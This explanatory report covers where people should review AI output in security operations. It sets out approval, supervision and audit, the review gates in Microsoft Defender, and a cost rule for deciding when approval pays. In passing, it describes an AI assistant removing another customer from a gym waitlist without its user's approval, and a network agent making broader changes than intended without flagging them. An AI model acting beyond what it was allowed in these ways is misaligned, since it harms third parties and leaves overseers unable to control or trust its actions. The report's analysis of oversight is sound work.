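# Where People Should Check AI Output in Security Work, and How Maturity Models Judge That Oversight

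## Where AI works in security teams and what a review gate is

In computer security, human review of AI output means that a person examines what an AI system has concluded or proposed and has the power to change the result. Security teams use AI to sort alerts, judge suspicious files, and write and repair code. AI makes mistakes in all of these jobs, and the consequences vary. An attacker may stay on the network unnoticed, or a hospital may lose a working computer because the software mistook a nurse's night shift for a break-in. Few organisations have the staff to check everything, so they have to choose which outputs a person reviews and whether the review happens before, during or after an action. They also need a way to tell whether the review works. Maturity models, which grade an organisation's practice on a staged scale, are one attempt to provide this.

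Much of the work falls to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Software developers do most of the rest.

### Three workflows

John Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training company, describes the same sequence in every security operations centre (SOC): collect data, detect threats in it, triage the alerts, investigate the ones that matter, and respond to real threats. The data come from sensors and logs. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers, records what programs do there, and can cut a machine off from the network. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers logs from across the organisation and raises an alert when activity matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR)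 platform runs playbooks, prepared sequences of actions for a given kind of event. These definitions follow *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a government guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, whose examples of automated response include quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials.

Software raises most alerts, but not all. In the annual survey covered by *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents said that endpoint alerts trigger a response from their SOC and 78% said the same of SIEM alerts, but 77% also named reports from users. Someone then has to do alert triage, which means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs investigation or is an attack. AI can read and sort the alerts, gather related logs and write up its reasons. Some products also carry out containment, which means limiting an attack, for example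 by isolating a computer or disabling an account.

A suspicious file, which may arrive as an email attachment, a download or a program on a memory stick, follows a different route. Protective software compares it with known malware. If nothing matches, the file goes to analysis. A tool may run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it should do no damage, or an AI may read its code and describe what it would do. If the analysis finds that the file is malicious, the software can quarantine it by moving it to where it cannot run. An analyst or the AI can also write a detection rule, which tells security tools what to flag or stop, so that other computers block the same file.

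A code change starts with a request, for example to fix a flaw that a scanner found. A developer or an AI coding tool writes the change and opens a pull request, which holds it for review before it joins the main code. A build pipeline, the chain of programs that turns source code into running software, tests and scans the change. A reviewer approves it or sends it back, and after approval the pipeline deploys the new version. Bromiley (2026) reports in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* that half of the practitioners surveyed said their security teams use generative AI to write code. In application security, the work of finding and fixing flaws in software, 67% use AI, up from 37% a year earlier.

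### The verdict and the action

A verdict is the AI's conclusion about an alert, a file or a piece of code. It changes nothing until a person or system acts on it. The products depend on this distinction between reaching a verdict and acting on it.

According to Microsoft's documentation, an investigation in its Defender security suite ends with a verdict on each piece of evidence, usually "malicious", "suspicious" or "no threats found". If the customer has chosen full automation, Defender acts on a malicious verdict on a device without waiting for approval, for example by quarantining a file. For a malicious email link or attachment, it only recommends an action, which needs approval. Action on a suspicious verdict needs approval in both cases, and Defender does nothing after "no threats found".

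So the same verdict from the same system can either remove a file immediately or add an item to someone's approval queue. Holding email for approval is only the default setting. Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* describes a setting that lets the software delete groups of malicious messages without a person's approval, unless the group exceeds 10,000 messages.

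Most of the damage from a false alarm comes from the action taken in response. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate the system, disrupting any service that depends on it. If the same mistaken verdict had gone to an analyst instead, the analyst would have spent a few minutes reading it.

### What counts as a review gate

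A review gate is a point where work stops until a person approves, changes or rejects the AI's output. Each part of this definition excludes something people often call oversight.

Permission limits are one example. An organisation can set up the AI's account so that it can isolate laptops but not servers. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody judges each case, so the limit blocks correct server isolations as well as mistaken ones. The AI can also still isolate the wrong laptops repeatedly.

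An automated test examines the particular output and can stop the work. The usual example is a build pipeline that rejects code with failing tests. But a program makes the decision using conditions that somebody wrote earlier, so an error that nobody anticipated passes through. A log records what the AI did but cannot stop it, and a person may read the log later or not at all. An organisation that has only logs therefore has no review gate, although logs are essential for finding out what happened.

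Real systems combine these mechanisms. In Defender, an investigation expands automatically when the same suspicious item turns up on other computers, but a person must approve the expansion once it would include ten or more devices, according to Microsoft's *Manage automated investigations*.

What happens when nobody responds to an approval request also matters. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a setting under which remediation of any file needs approval. If nobody responds within seven days, the request lapses and the software treats it as rejected. The file then stays where it is, which is safe only if the file is harmless. If the software instead treated lapsed requests as approved, the setting would not be a review gate, because it would delay remediation without requiring anyone to review it.

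Microsoft recommends doing without this gate. It says that customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower settings. Microsoft is reporting on its own product, and it gives no count of harmless files removed by mistake. Customers who choose full automation may also differ from the others in ways that affect the number. Still, the recommendation has some merit, because every gate delays some correct actions and a real attacker can use that time.

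### One alert, several places to check

In a hypothetical case, the endpoint software on an accountant's laptop reports at 02:10 that a spreadsheet has started a script, which has contacted a server unknown to the company. An AI reads the alert and the surrounding logs. It concludes that this is an attack and recommends isolating the laptop and blocking the server's address across the company. The organisation could have a person check the AI's work at any of the following points.

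| Where the person checks | What has happened by then | If the AI is wrong | If the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict, before any action | Nothing | The analyst closes the alert and the accountant never hears of it | The attacker keeps working until an analyst is free |
| The isolation, before it happens | The case is open as an attack and others may be preparing to respond | The analyst refuses, but has to correct the record too | The attacker still has the laptop while the request waits |
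| The isolation, after it happens | The laptop is off the network | The accountant cannot work until someone reconnects it | The attacker loses the connection within moments |
| The company-wide block, before it happens | The laptop is off the network | The analyst spares every other office the loss of what may be a supplier's website | Other computers can still reach the server until approval |

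The AI's output is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how much harm a mistake has done by the time a person sees it, and in how much time a real attacker gets. An organisation can combine rows. For example, it might let the laptop go offline at once, since reconnecting it is easy, but require a person to approve the company-wide block first.

If the AI had instead called the alert harmless, it would have recommended no action, and no request would have reached the gates in front of the isolation and the block. Only someone who checked the verdict itself, or later reviewed a sample of closed alerts, could have noticed the mistake. Gates in front of actions are therefore good at stopping false alarms but nearly useless against missed attacks. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations. The interviewees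 said that as they handed more work to language models, their worry moved from false positives, the traditional burden of the job, to attacks that go unseen because people relied on the model too much.

Most teams probably can't have a person check every AI verdict. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated, and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. Dropzone sells AI to SOCs, so it benefits if the share of uninvestigated alerts looks large. But if the 55% figure is even roughly right, the alternative to an unchecked AI verdict is often that no person looks at the alert at all.

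### What security teams report

The most detailed recent figures come from the 2026 SANS AI Survey, which surveyed 536 practitioners and, with separate questions, 57 senior security leaders. All 536 practitioners said their organisation was using AI or planning to, so the survey cannot show how common AI is among organisations in general. Every figure is self-reported. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and Fortinet, and Bromiley, who wrote the report, works for the security vendor Prophet Security.

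Within that group, 78% said they actively use AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. SANS highlights that only 27% call their deployment mature production, but another 11% chose "mission-critical" and 7% chose "fully autonomous", described in the questionnaire as AI operating with very little oversight. In total, 45% rated their deployment as mature or beyond, while 54% described a pilot or an early deployment that was not essential. These deployment percentages appear to cover only respondents who already use AI.

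Of the teams surveyed, 39% use automated incident response. That figure doesn't show how many of them have a person review the action first, so it doesn't measure how often AI acts alone. In answer to a separate question, 49% of respondents said they trust AI to classify threats without human involvement, the highest share for any task. For incident response the share was 37%, but only 30% trust AI to confirm that a threat is real. This ordering is odd, because responding correctly depends on first confirming the threat.

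Most of the practitioners (63%) reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% the year before. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the report, doubts that the AI got worse and thinks that teams are now using it at a large enough scale to see its faults. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in twelve months, and 9% said that it had happened more than 20 times. These counts don't give an error rate, because they don't include how many alerts the AI handled. They also cover only the errors that someone noticed. Just 25% of respondents track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, so most teams have little idea how many it missed.

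More organisations use AI than have settled where it belongs in the work. Crowley surveyed 444 people in monitoring and security operations, and 69 executives answered a parallel survey. Among the 444, 79% said they use AI or machine learning, but only 36% said it is part of a defined SOC workflow, which leaves 43% using it outside one. This matters because a review gate needs a fixed place in a process. When an analyst pastes an alert into a chatbot on her own initiative, she is the only reviewer, and her manager may not know there was any AI output to review.

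Incident investigation was the most common use of AI in the SANS AI Survey, at 47%, but interviews and observed use suggest that practitioners are more cautious. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed valued language models for reports and summaries but rejected them for detection and incident analysis. The results may differ partly because the interviews focused on general-purpose language models, while the survey used a broader definition of AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on building an AI assistant inside a working SOC, cites a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts made over ten months. The analysts mostly used the models on demand to interpret technical data and polish their writing, and made the decisions themselves. The study recorded what people did, but 45 analysts are too few to represent the profession.

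The broadest figures on human approval come from a poll of more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security and governance by ISACA (2026), a professional association for those fields. ISACA asked about AI across the whole organisation, so the answers cover areas such as marketing and finance as well as security. Only 36% said people approve most AI-generated actions before execution. Another 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, 11% said people step in only when alerted, and 20% did not know.

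The answers were weaker still on stopping an AI system that has gone wrong. Of the respondents, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt one during a security incident. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% did not know whether a documented process for shutdown or override existed. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that 12% said their organisation has such a process and tests it regularly. Some of the people who answered "don't know" work in audit or privacy and would never shut down a system themselves, so the poll probably overstates how many organisations have no working way to do it. It is less reassuring that auditors may be among them, because their job includes checking that a way exists.

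## Approval, supervision and audit

People can review an AI system's actions in three ways. The system can wait for a person's approval before it acts, act while a person supervises, or act and have a person audit the work later.

In approval before action, often called "human in the loop", the AI proposes an action and waits for a person to agree before taking it. In supervision during action, or "human on the loop", the AI acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. In audit after action, the AI acts alone and people later examine all or a sample of what it did. Audit has no common "loop" name, and some writers include it under "human on the loop", which makes their recommendations hard to compare.

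*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates approval from supervision by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" if the process then produces no decision, and a "switch" if the decision goes out anyway but she can redirect the process. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even when it is routine. The distinction describes a person's place in the process, not how well she does the job. For Baum and Laux, someone who clicks "approve" every time without judging anything is in the loop but provides no real oversight.

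### What each mode can prevent, undo or discover

Suppose an AI wrongly concludes that malware is spreading through an office and decides to isolate 40 laptops, one after another. If the AI needs approval, an analyst refuses and all 40 stay online. Under supervision, an analyst who steps in after the sixth isolation prevents the other 34 and has to reconnect six laptops. If the only check is an audit the next morning, all 40 laptops are offline overnight. The auditor can reconnect them and change the rule that caused the mistake, but this prevents only future isolations.

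If the AI wipes the laptops instead of isolating them, the supervisor still saves 34, but she can't recover data stored only on the first six. The auditor finds out what the company has lost. Whether anyone can undo a mistake depends on the action and how soon someone notices. Defender keeps a history of remediation actions that serves as an audit log, and staff can use it to reverse some of them ("certain actions", in Microsoft's words).

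Approval prevents only the mistakes that reach the reviewer and that she recognises. If she approves a mistaken isolation, someone has to find the error later through supervision or audit. When the AI misses an attack, it proposes no action for her to approve. An audit of closed alerts may find the attack, but by then the intruder may have had days on the network.

### Four stages and one phishing email

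Saying that a person approves the AI's work is still vague, because the work has several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A paper on the STS Roundtable site describes the four stages as a refinement of Sheridan and Verplank's older ten-level scale, which had only one dimension.

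Microsoft's phishing agent shows why the stages matter. (Microsoft has since developed it into a Security Alert Triage Agent that also handles identity and cloud alerts.) When an employee reports a suspicious message, the report creates an alert, which starts the agent. According to Microsoft, the agent can open attachments and links in a safe environment, examine screenshots, consult threat intelligence and search the organisation's other security data. A language model then judges whether the message is phishing, and no analyst takes part in any of these steps.

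If the agent decides that the message is phishing, the case stays open for an analyst. Another part of Defender looks for similar messages and proposes remedies, such as deleting them from people's mailboxes. Microsoft says that by default a member of the security team must approve these remedies first. If the agent decides that the report was a false alarm, it closes the alert itself.

| Stage | If the verdict is "phishing" | If the verdict is "false alarm" |
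|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent does it alone | The agent does it alone |
| Analysing it | The agent does it alone | The agent does it alone |
| Choosing an action | Software proposes deletion and an analyst decides | The agent decides to close the alert |
| Carrying it out | Software deletes the messages after approval | The agent closes the alert |

A company using this product could accurately say that it keeps a human in the loop for deletions. But the agent closes reports it judges harmless without asking anyone, even though calling a real phishing email harmless is the more dangerous mistake. In most organisations, more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms, according to *Announcing Public Preview*, a Microsoft blog post by cristinadagamah (2025) that gives no source for the figure. If that figure is right and the agent's verdicts are roughly accurate, the agent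 closes more than 900 of every 1,000 reports without human approval.

Audit is the remaining check on closed alerts. Analysts can filter the queue for the agent's cases, read its reasons and change its classification. Microsoft advises customers to give the people who monitor the agent at least the same permissions as the agent. Without them, a reviewer might be unable to open the email that the agent judged. Microsoft also notes that a changed classification is recorded but affects the agent's later decisions only if the analyst explicitly chooses to teach it. If the analyst skips that step, the agent may repeat the mistake.

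A subtler weakness of the deletion gate is that the analyst may not check the agent's analysis. If she opens the original email and makes up her own mind, she checks both the analysis and the proposed deletion. If she reads only the agent's explanation, she checks only whether deletion makes sense given that the message is phishing. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate question from the gate and the switch, because a person may be necessary to a decision without having formed her judgement independently of the machine.

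A useful description of oversight has to include the stage and the output as well as the mode. For this product, it might be: "Nobody approves the verdict, but an analyst approves deletions. The agent closes false alarms alone, and we review a sample each week."

### Hard cases

Microsoft's *The Action center* explains that Defender staff can select several pending actions at once if they are of the same type, such as quarantining a file. An analyst who finds 200 quarantine requests waiting can therefore select them all and click "approve". This counts as approval because the work stopped until a person released it, but it doesn't show that she judged each action. At five seconds each, that would take nearly 17 minutes.

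If she took one minute, she may still have done her job properly. Batch approval is a real check only to the extent that one fact decides the whole batch. When all 200 files are copies of the same attachment, checking one carefully is enough to decide on all of them. But actions of the same type can have different justifications. A queue of 200 quarantines could contain 199 copies of a piece of malware and the company's payroll program.

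Baum and Laux class batch review before release as a delayed form of supervision, because the reviewer can still intervene before the decisions take effect. This is hard to reconcile with their own rule about compulsory sign-offs, since the reviewer acts as an approval gate if nothing in the batch goes out until she releases it.

A request for approval may also carry a deadline, after which the action goes ahead if nobody has responded. Such timed consent is at most supervision. Baum and Laux point to the same break between two adjacent levels of the automation scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used. At one level, the computer acts if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto, so the person can stop the action but no longer has to authorize it.

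If an action comes up at 02:10, when nobody is on shift, a true approval request holds it until morning. A 30-minute veto window lets it through without anyone having seen it, so there is no supervision either. A veto window can still be sensible when waiting is more dangerous than a mistake. The log should then distinguish "approved by an analyst" from "nobody objected", because an auditor will otherwise count both as reviews. An expiry time alone does not show which design a product uses. Pending email actions in Defender time out after a week, according to Microsoft's *Review and manage remediation actions in Office 365*. For files, as noted earlier, Defender treats a lapsed request as rejected.

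A stop button prevents harm only if the supervisor can notice the action, understand it, decide whether to stop it, and get the command through before the action finishes. If the AI disables an account in two seconds and the analyst needs ninety seconds to read the case, she can't stop it in time, but she is still supervising if she can quickly enable the account again. If the AI has instead deleted the only copy of some logs, she can't stop or reverse the deletion, so she is supervising in name only and is in effect doing an early audit.

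Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency. The driver has no time to correct it and so isn't meaningfully supervising. Longer tasks can have the same problem when they consist of many fast steps. In a twenty-minute investigation, an analyst may have only seconds to review the step that matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

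In the last case, a person approves a policy but not the individual actions taken under it. Suppose a hospital's security manager signs a rule in March that lets the AI isolate any laptop with a malicious verdict, and in October the AI isolates a nurse's laptop by mistake. Nobody approved that isolation. It was supervised if someone was watching, is audited if someone checks it later, and otherwise gets no review.

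Baum and Laux count rules set in advance as a form of human control, which they call "anticipatory" and place on the loop, but only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the rule. They regard a rule that nobody can revisit as ordinary design. For actions as fast as emergency braking, adjusting the thresholds beforehand may be the only way people can influence the outcome. Adjusting thresholds cannot settle whether a particular laptop should go offline.

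In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel, a technology chief at the networking vendor Extreme Networks, worries that small delegations, each reasonable, add up to "something nobody explicitly signed off on". He describes an agent that repairs a network fault at four in the morning. The agent also makes three other changes, broader than anyone intended, and its constraints don't require it to flag them. A person reads the logs later and assumes all is well.

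### Which mode should be the default

In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which covered fields such as energy and defence surveillance, almost all participants described approval as the current default, and many expected a move towards supervision as confidence grew. The ISACA poll described earlier suggests that practice may already be looser than that.

Those who want supervision to be the default cite speed and volume. Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, told a conference panel in March 2026 that a human in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", meaning an attack by AI agents (IT Brew, *Will humans always be in the loop?*, 2026). Google sells AI defences, so it gains if customers accept this. But the security chiefs of Vodafone and PayPal, which are not security vendors, took a similar view on the same panel.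 Emma Smith of Vodafone said that approval is not a long-term solution for operations at scale, because companies rely most on technical controls they can prove over time. PayPal has already stopped using human-led defence in some cases where it has high confidence in the automation.

The security vendor ReliaQuest makes the bluntest argument about volume. Its article *Human-in-the-Loop vs Human-on-the-Loop* calls approval the wrong default for most of what a SOC handles. It argues that signing off every action recreates the bottleneck that automation was supposed to remove and turns teams into "button-clickers". The article ends by promoting ReliaQuest's own platform, but the complaint has support outside the industry. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

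ReliaQuest's argument doesn't distinguish clearly enough between actions and alerts, though. The company says that a SOC handles thousands of alerts a day and asks what automation is for if analysts must sign off every one. But most alerts lead to no containment. In the phishing case, if Microsoft's figure is right, fewer than one report in ten would produce a deletion for anyone to approve. Volume is therefore a strong reason not to require approval of every verdict, but a weaker reason to drop approval of containment. Speed is a stronger reason to drop approval of containment than of verdicts, because an attacker benefits when an isolation has to wait, while closing a false alarm is rarely urgent.

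The first reason to require human approval is that some actions cannot be undone. ReliaQuest accepts this and wants sign-off before an AI wipes a device whose evidence has not been copied, or shuts down a service that customers are using. Builders of coding agents seem to have reached a similar view. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of agent workflows and found human approval in 36% of them, mostly where an action was destructive, financial, external or in a production system. The paper also cites a study in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, and concludes that the checkpoint belongs at the irreversible step.

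The other reason to require approval is that an action may disrupt the business. Splunk's *SOC Automation* advises customers to have playbooks pause for an analyst before they disable a user account or isolate a device. An analyst can reverse either action in minutes, but a salesperson may lose a customer in that time. Splunk sells security monitoring and automation software and presents these pauses as a way to build trust in automation, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. ReliaQuest would lock an ordinary user's account under supervision and consider requiring approval for an executive's. The two vendors agree about catastrophic actions but differ over everyday reversible ones, where the choice depends on how the harm from a mistake compares with the harm from a delay.

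Some people accept that human approval will become less common but think most organisations aren't ready for that. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, which sells code-security tools, told IT Brew that many organisations lack the maturity to let AI control their security. David Boda, security chief at the building society Nationwide, said he would not let an AI agent lead its defence today, but he wants to make that possible in case criminals adopt the technology.

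Randall Degges of Snyk, another code-security vendor, suggested to IT Brew deciding when to remove the person by logging the AI's decisions, having a human say whether they would have made the same ones, and watching the agreement rate approach 100%. Audit results would then justify giving up human approval. But a single score can mislead. If one alert in a hundred is a real attack, an AI that calls every alert harmless will agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time.

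Much of what this debate calls supervision is audit. In Nispel's example of "human on the loop" done well, an agent fixes a fault at two in the morning without notifying anyone, and a person reads a summary when the working day begins. ReliaQuest's reviewer "watches patterns of outcomes". Both arrangements may be adequate for changes that are easy to reverse, but neither lets a person stop an action in progress. That would require someone on shift with time to watch, and these proposals are meant to save analysts' time.

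Analysts may want neither approval nor supervision. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. They preferred to do a task entirely themselves or leave it entirely to the machine, with little interest in anything in between. These preferences suggest that analysts would put up some resistance to either approval or supervision as a default, but they do not show which catches more mistakes.

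## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

ReliaQuest and Splunk disagree about locking user accounts. An organisation has to settle the same question for every kind of action its AI can take, by deciding whether a mistaken action does more harm than a late one.

### What makes a mistake costly

Most official advice starts with how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. In May 2026, the US government's civilian cyber security agency announced joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies in five countries (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026), says organisations should classify each action an agent can take by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies want a person to approve actions where an error would do serious damage, such as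 resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also want requests to delete logs to wait for a person's approval, presumably because the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on who is trying to reverse it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. To get a place, it removed another customer from the waiting list without the user's approval, and it could not put that customer back. Someone at the gym with more access could perhaps have done so, but only after learning what had happened.

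The number of systems an action affects matters because an AI can repeat one mistake very quickly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Done Right* (2026), the security vendor Strike48 asks readers to imagine telling their board that an AI quarantined 200 computers at 2 a.m. over a false alarm. One bad verdict could cause all 200 quarantines, so even an AI with a low error rate can take a whole department offline.

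That error rate also varies with the type of case. An AI may judge phishing emails well and unusual database traffic badly, and a single accuracy figure for the product would not show the difference. *L0–L4 Automation Maturity*, part of the documentation for the SOC automation product AiSOC, makes a similar point about permissions: trust is "earned per-action-class, not per-product".

However, Google and others cite the harm caused by delay as a reason to favour supervision. Some official advice now leans the same way. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (ASD's ACSC, July 2026) warns that attackers may use AI to develop exploits within hours. It recommends that boards accept more frequent short outages of internet-facing services, including outages from a faulty patch. It also advises organisations to patch those services automatically if the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low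 or the patch is easy to roll back.

Finally, some mistakes are harder to notice than others. The owner of a wrongly isolated laptop calls the help desk, but nobody reports a wrongly closed alert or a detection rule that now ignores a folder it should scan. An analyst could reverse either mistake in seconds, but the harm continues until she learns of it.

### A rule for when a gate pays

These criteria often conflict. Cutting off a production database can stop the company's business, but leaving it connected during a real attack can cost even more. Rough estimates of both costs help in deciding whether the action needs a person's approval.

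The idea is at least a quarter of a century old. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing how often each misses failures or raises false alarms, and what those errors cost. In security work the organisation usually has a narrower choice, because the AI has already made its proposal. A gate then pays when

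p·q·L > c + (1 − p)(D + f·M)

The symbols mean:

- p: the chance that the AI's proposal is wrong
- q: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals the reviewer stops
- L: the loss from a wrong action
- c: the cost of one review
- D: the cost of the delay when the proposal is right
- f: the share of right proposals the reviewer rejects by mistake
- M: the loss from then failing to act

Without a gate, the organisation expects to lose p·L on each proposal. With a gate, it spends c on each proposal and still loses p(1 − q)L on average to wrong actions that the reviewer lets through. When the proposal is right, it also loses something to the delay and sometimes to a mistaken rejection. The gate therefore prevents an expected loss of p·q·L, and the right-hand side of the rule is the expected loss it adds through review, delay and mistaken rejections.

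In this example with invented figures, a company is considering whether to require a person's approval for two actions. The AI is wrong in 5% of its proposals. The reviewer catches 70% of the wrong proposals and rejects 2% of the right ones, and each review costs $20.

| | Isolate a laptop | Isolate a production database |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong action (L) | $500 | $200,000 |
| Cost of delay (D) | $300 | $3,000 |
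| Loss from failing to act (M) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| What the gate saves per proposal | $17.50 | $7,000 |
| What the gate costs per proposal | $685 | $4,770 |
| Does the gate pay? | No | Yes |

The laptop result is hard to overturn, because even a reviewer who answered instantly and never rejected a correct proposal would cost $20 and save $17.50. With the figures in the table, the AI would have to be wrong about 69% of the time for the gate to break even.

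The database result is much more sensitive to these assumptions. If the reviewer catches only 40% of wrong proposals, the gate saves $4,000, which is less than it costs. It breaks even at a catch rate of about 48%, so a company that has never measured its reviewers can't know whether the gate saves money overall. The gate also loses money if the AI's error rate is 3% instead of 5%, because it then saves $4,200 and costs $4,870.

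When the catch rate is low, the company can make the gate cheaper instead of letting the AI isolate databases on its own. If an analyst on call cuts the cost of delay from $3,000 to $500, the gate costs $2,395, and even the reviewer who catches 40% is worth having.

The other criteria affect the same variables. An easy undo lowers L, but only if someone notices the mistake, so L should include the harm done before then. The number of systems matters only if it makes some losses grow faster than others. If the AI proposes to isolate 200 laptops and every loss in the table grows 200-fold, the gate still isn't worthwhile. It starts to become worthwhile if the harm from a mistake grows faster than the other losses, which is plausible because a sales team can work around one missing laptop but not 200.

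### The cost of rejecting a correct proposal

Human reviewers can introduce errors as well as stop them, though arguments for human review tend to focus on the errors they stop. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates three layers of AI-assisted detection, with an analyst who reviews some alerts while the software acts on the rest directly. The analyst stops 95% of false alarms but also dismisses 10% of real attacks (q = 0.95 and f = 0.10 in the terms above).

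When the analyst reviewed every alert instead of 12% of them, the share of attacks the system acted on fell from 97.1% to 88.5%, but the chance that harmless activity led to an action also fell, from 12.6% to 0.7%.

The decline follows from the numbers Aljumaily and colleagues chose. The detectors flag 98.4% of attacks, and an analyst who accepts nine in ten of those leaves 88.5% of all attacks flagged. The researchers also assume that an unreviewed response always works, and they acknowledge that more review becomes worthwhile if such responses can fail. So the simulation isn't evidence about real analysts, but it shows how quickly mistaken rejections add up.

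It also shows how much the decision depends on p. Attacks make up only 2% of the simulated activity, so roughly 88% of the alerts are false alarms. A company that isolated a laptop for every alert would want a gate, even with the modest losses in the table.

Aljumaily and colleagues interpret their result as support for reviewing some, but not all, alerts. I expect many SOC managers would agree, but the equations don't quite prove it.

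Because the simulated analyst reviews a random selection of alerts, reviewing each extra one does as much good and as much harm as reviewing the last. If the company puts a fixed price on each missed attack and each false alarm, its best choice is to have her review every alert or none. Reviewing some of the alerts makes sense only if the system can pick out the ones where a person is most useful.

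### Letting confidence decide

One way to pick the actions that need approval is deferral by confidence. The system acts when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the remaining cases to a person. The classic version is Chow's reject rule, from 1970. Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and passing a case to a person carries a penalty of r, which is less than a half. The system should decide alone whenever its chance of error is below r. If it is 90% sure, for example, the expected penalty for deciding alone is 0.1, so it should do so when r is greater than 0.1.

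*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* works through the case where r is 0.2.

In this 2020 paper's example, the system calls an alert an attack if the probability is above 80%, calls it harmless if the probability is below 20%, and passes everything in between to a person. It treats an alert at 88% the same as one at 96%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the penalty for passing a case to a person can vary from case to case, so a company could set a different threshold at night, when analysts' time is scarcer.

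The cost rule gives thresholds of the same kind. Solving it for p shows how likely an error must be before the gate pays:

p = (c + D + f·M) / (q·L + D + f·M)

For the laptop this comes to 0.69, so the AI can isolate it without approval when its confidence in an attack is at least 31%. For the database it comes to 0.035, so the AI's confidence must be more than 96.5%. A threshold as low as 31% is reasonable for the laptop because a wrong isolation costs $500, while an ignored attack costs $20,000.

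Closing an alert is also an action and needs its own threshold for approval. If a missed attack costs $20,000, the reviewer catches 70% of wrong closures and delay costs nothing, a $20 review is worth its cost when more than about one in 700 closed alerts is a real attack. Few teams could tell whether their closures exceed that rate, since only a quarter of the practitioners in the SANS AI Survey track how many real threats their AI catches.

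Filtering systems often use a different limit, based on the share of real attacks they hide. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, designers try to suppress as many alerts as possible while keeping that share tolerable, typically under 2% in production. That limit doesn't account for how much damage each hidden attack could do. A company that receives 60 real attack alerts a month could miss one every month and stay within the limit.

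Chow's rule applies the same fixed penalty whenever a case goes to a person, regardless of how good she is. Research on learning to defer tries to account for her ability. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model that either decides a case or hands it to an expert, and that adapts to the expert's strengths. It can keep a difficult case if the expert would probably do worse, and hand over an easier one if she is nearly always right.

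This creates practical problems. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier work for neglecting the unequal costs of different errors. Most of them work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Their method also limits each reviewer's workload, which a SOC would need too. If the system hands 400 cases to two analysts on a night shift, most will wait.

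*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand et al., 2025) applies the approach to SOC alerts. The system it describes learns from analysts' feedback which alerts to rank itself and which to pass to people. It ranked critical alerts 13–16% more accurately than the comparison systems on one standard set of network data, and 60–67% more accurately on another. On the first set, it also passed 37% fewer alerts to people.

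Those gains may not carry over to a working SOC. The 2026 survey notes that the feedback was simulated, the accuracy measure was nonstandard and the paper did not disclose its baselines. Tests with people are scarce elsewhere too. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a 40-participant experiment to test whether better confidence signals help people triage alerts, but leaves it for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

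### When the confidence is wrong

Any threshold relies on calibration, meaning that cases marked 90% certain turn out to be right about 90% of the time. Suppose the AI reports 98% confidence in a database isolation but is right in only 90% of such cases. Its reported confidence exceeds the 96.5% threshold, so it acts without review, which costs the company an average of $9,480 per proposal. The same miscalibration doesn't change the laptop decision, because 90% is still far above the 31% threshold.

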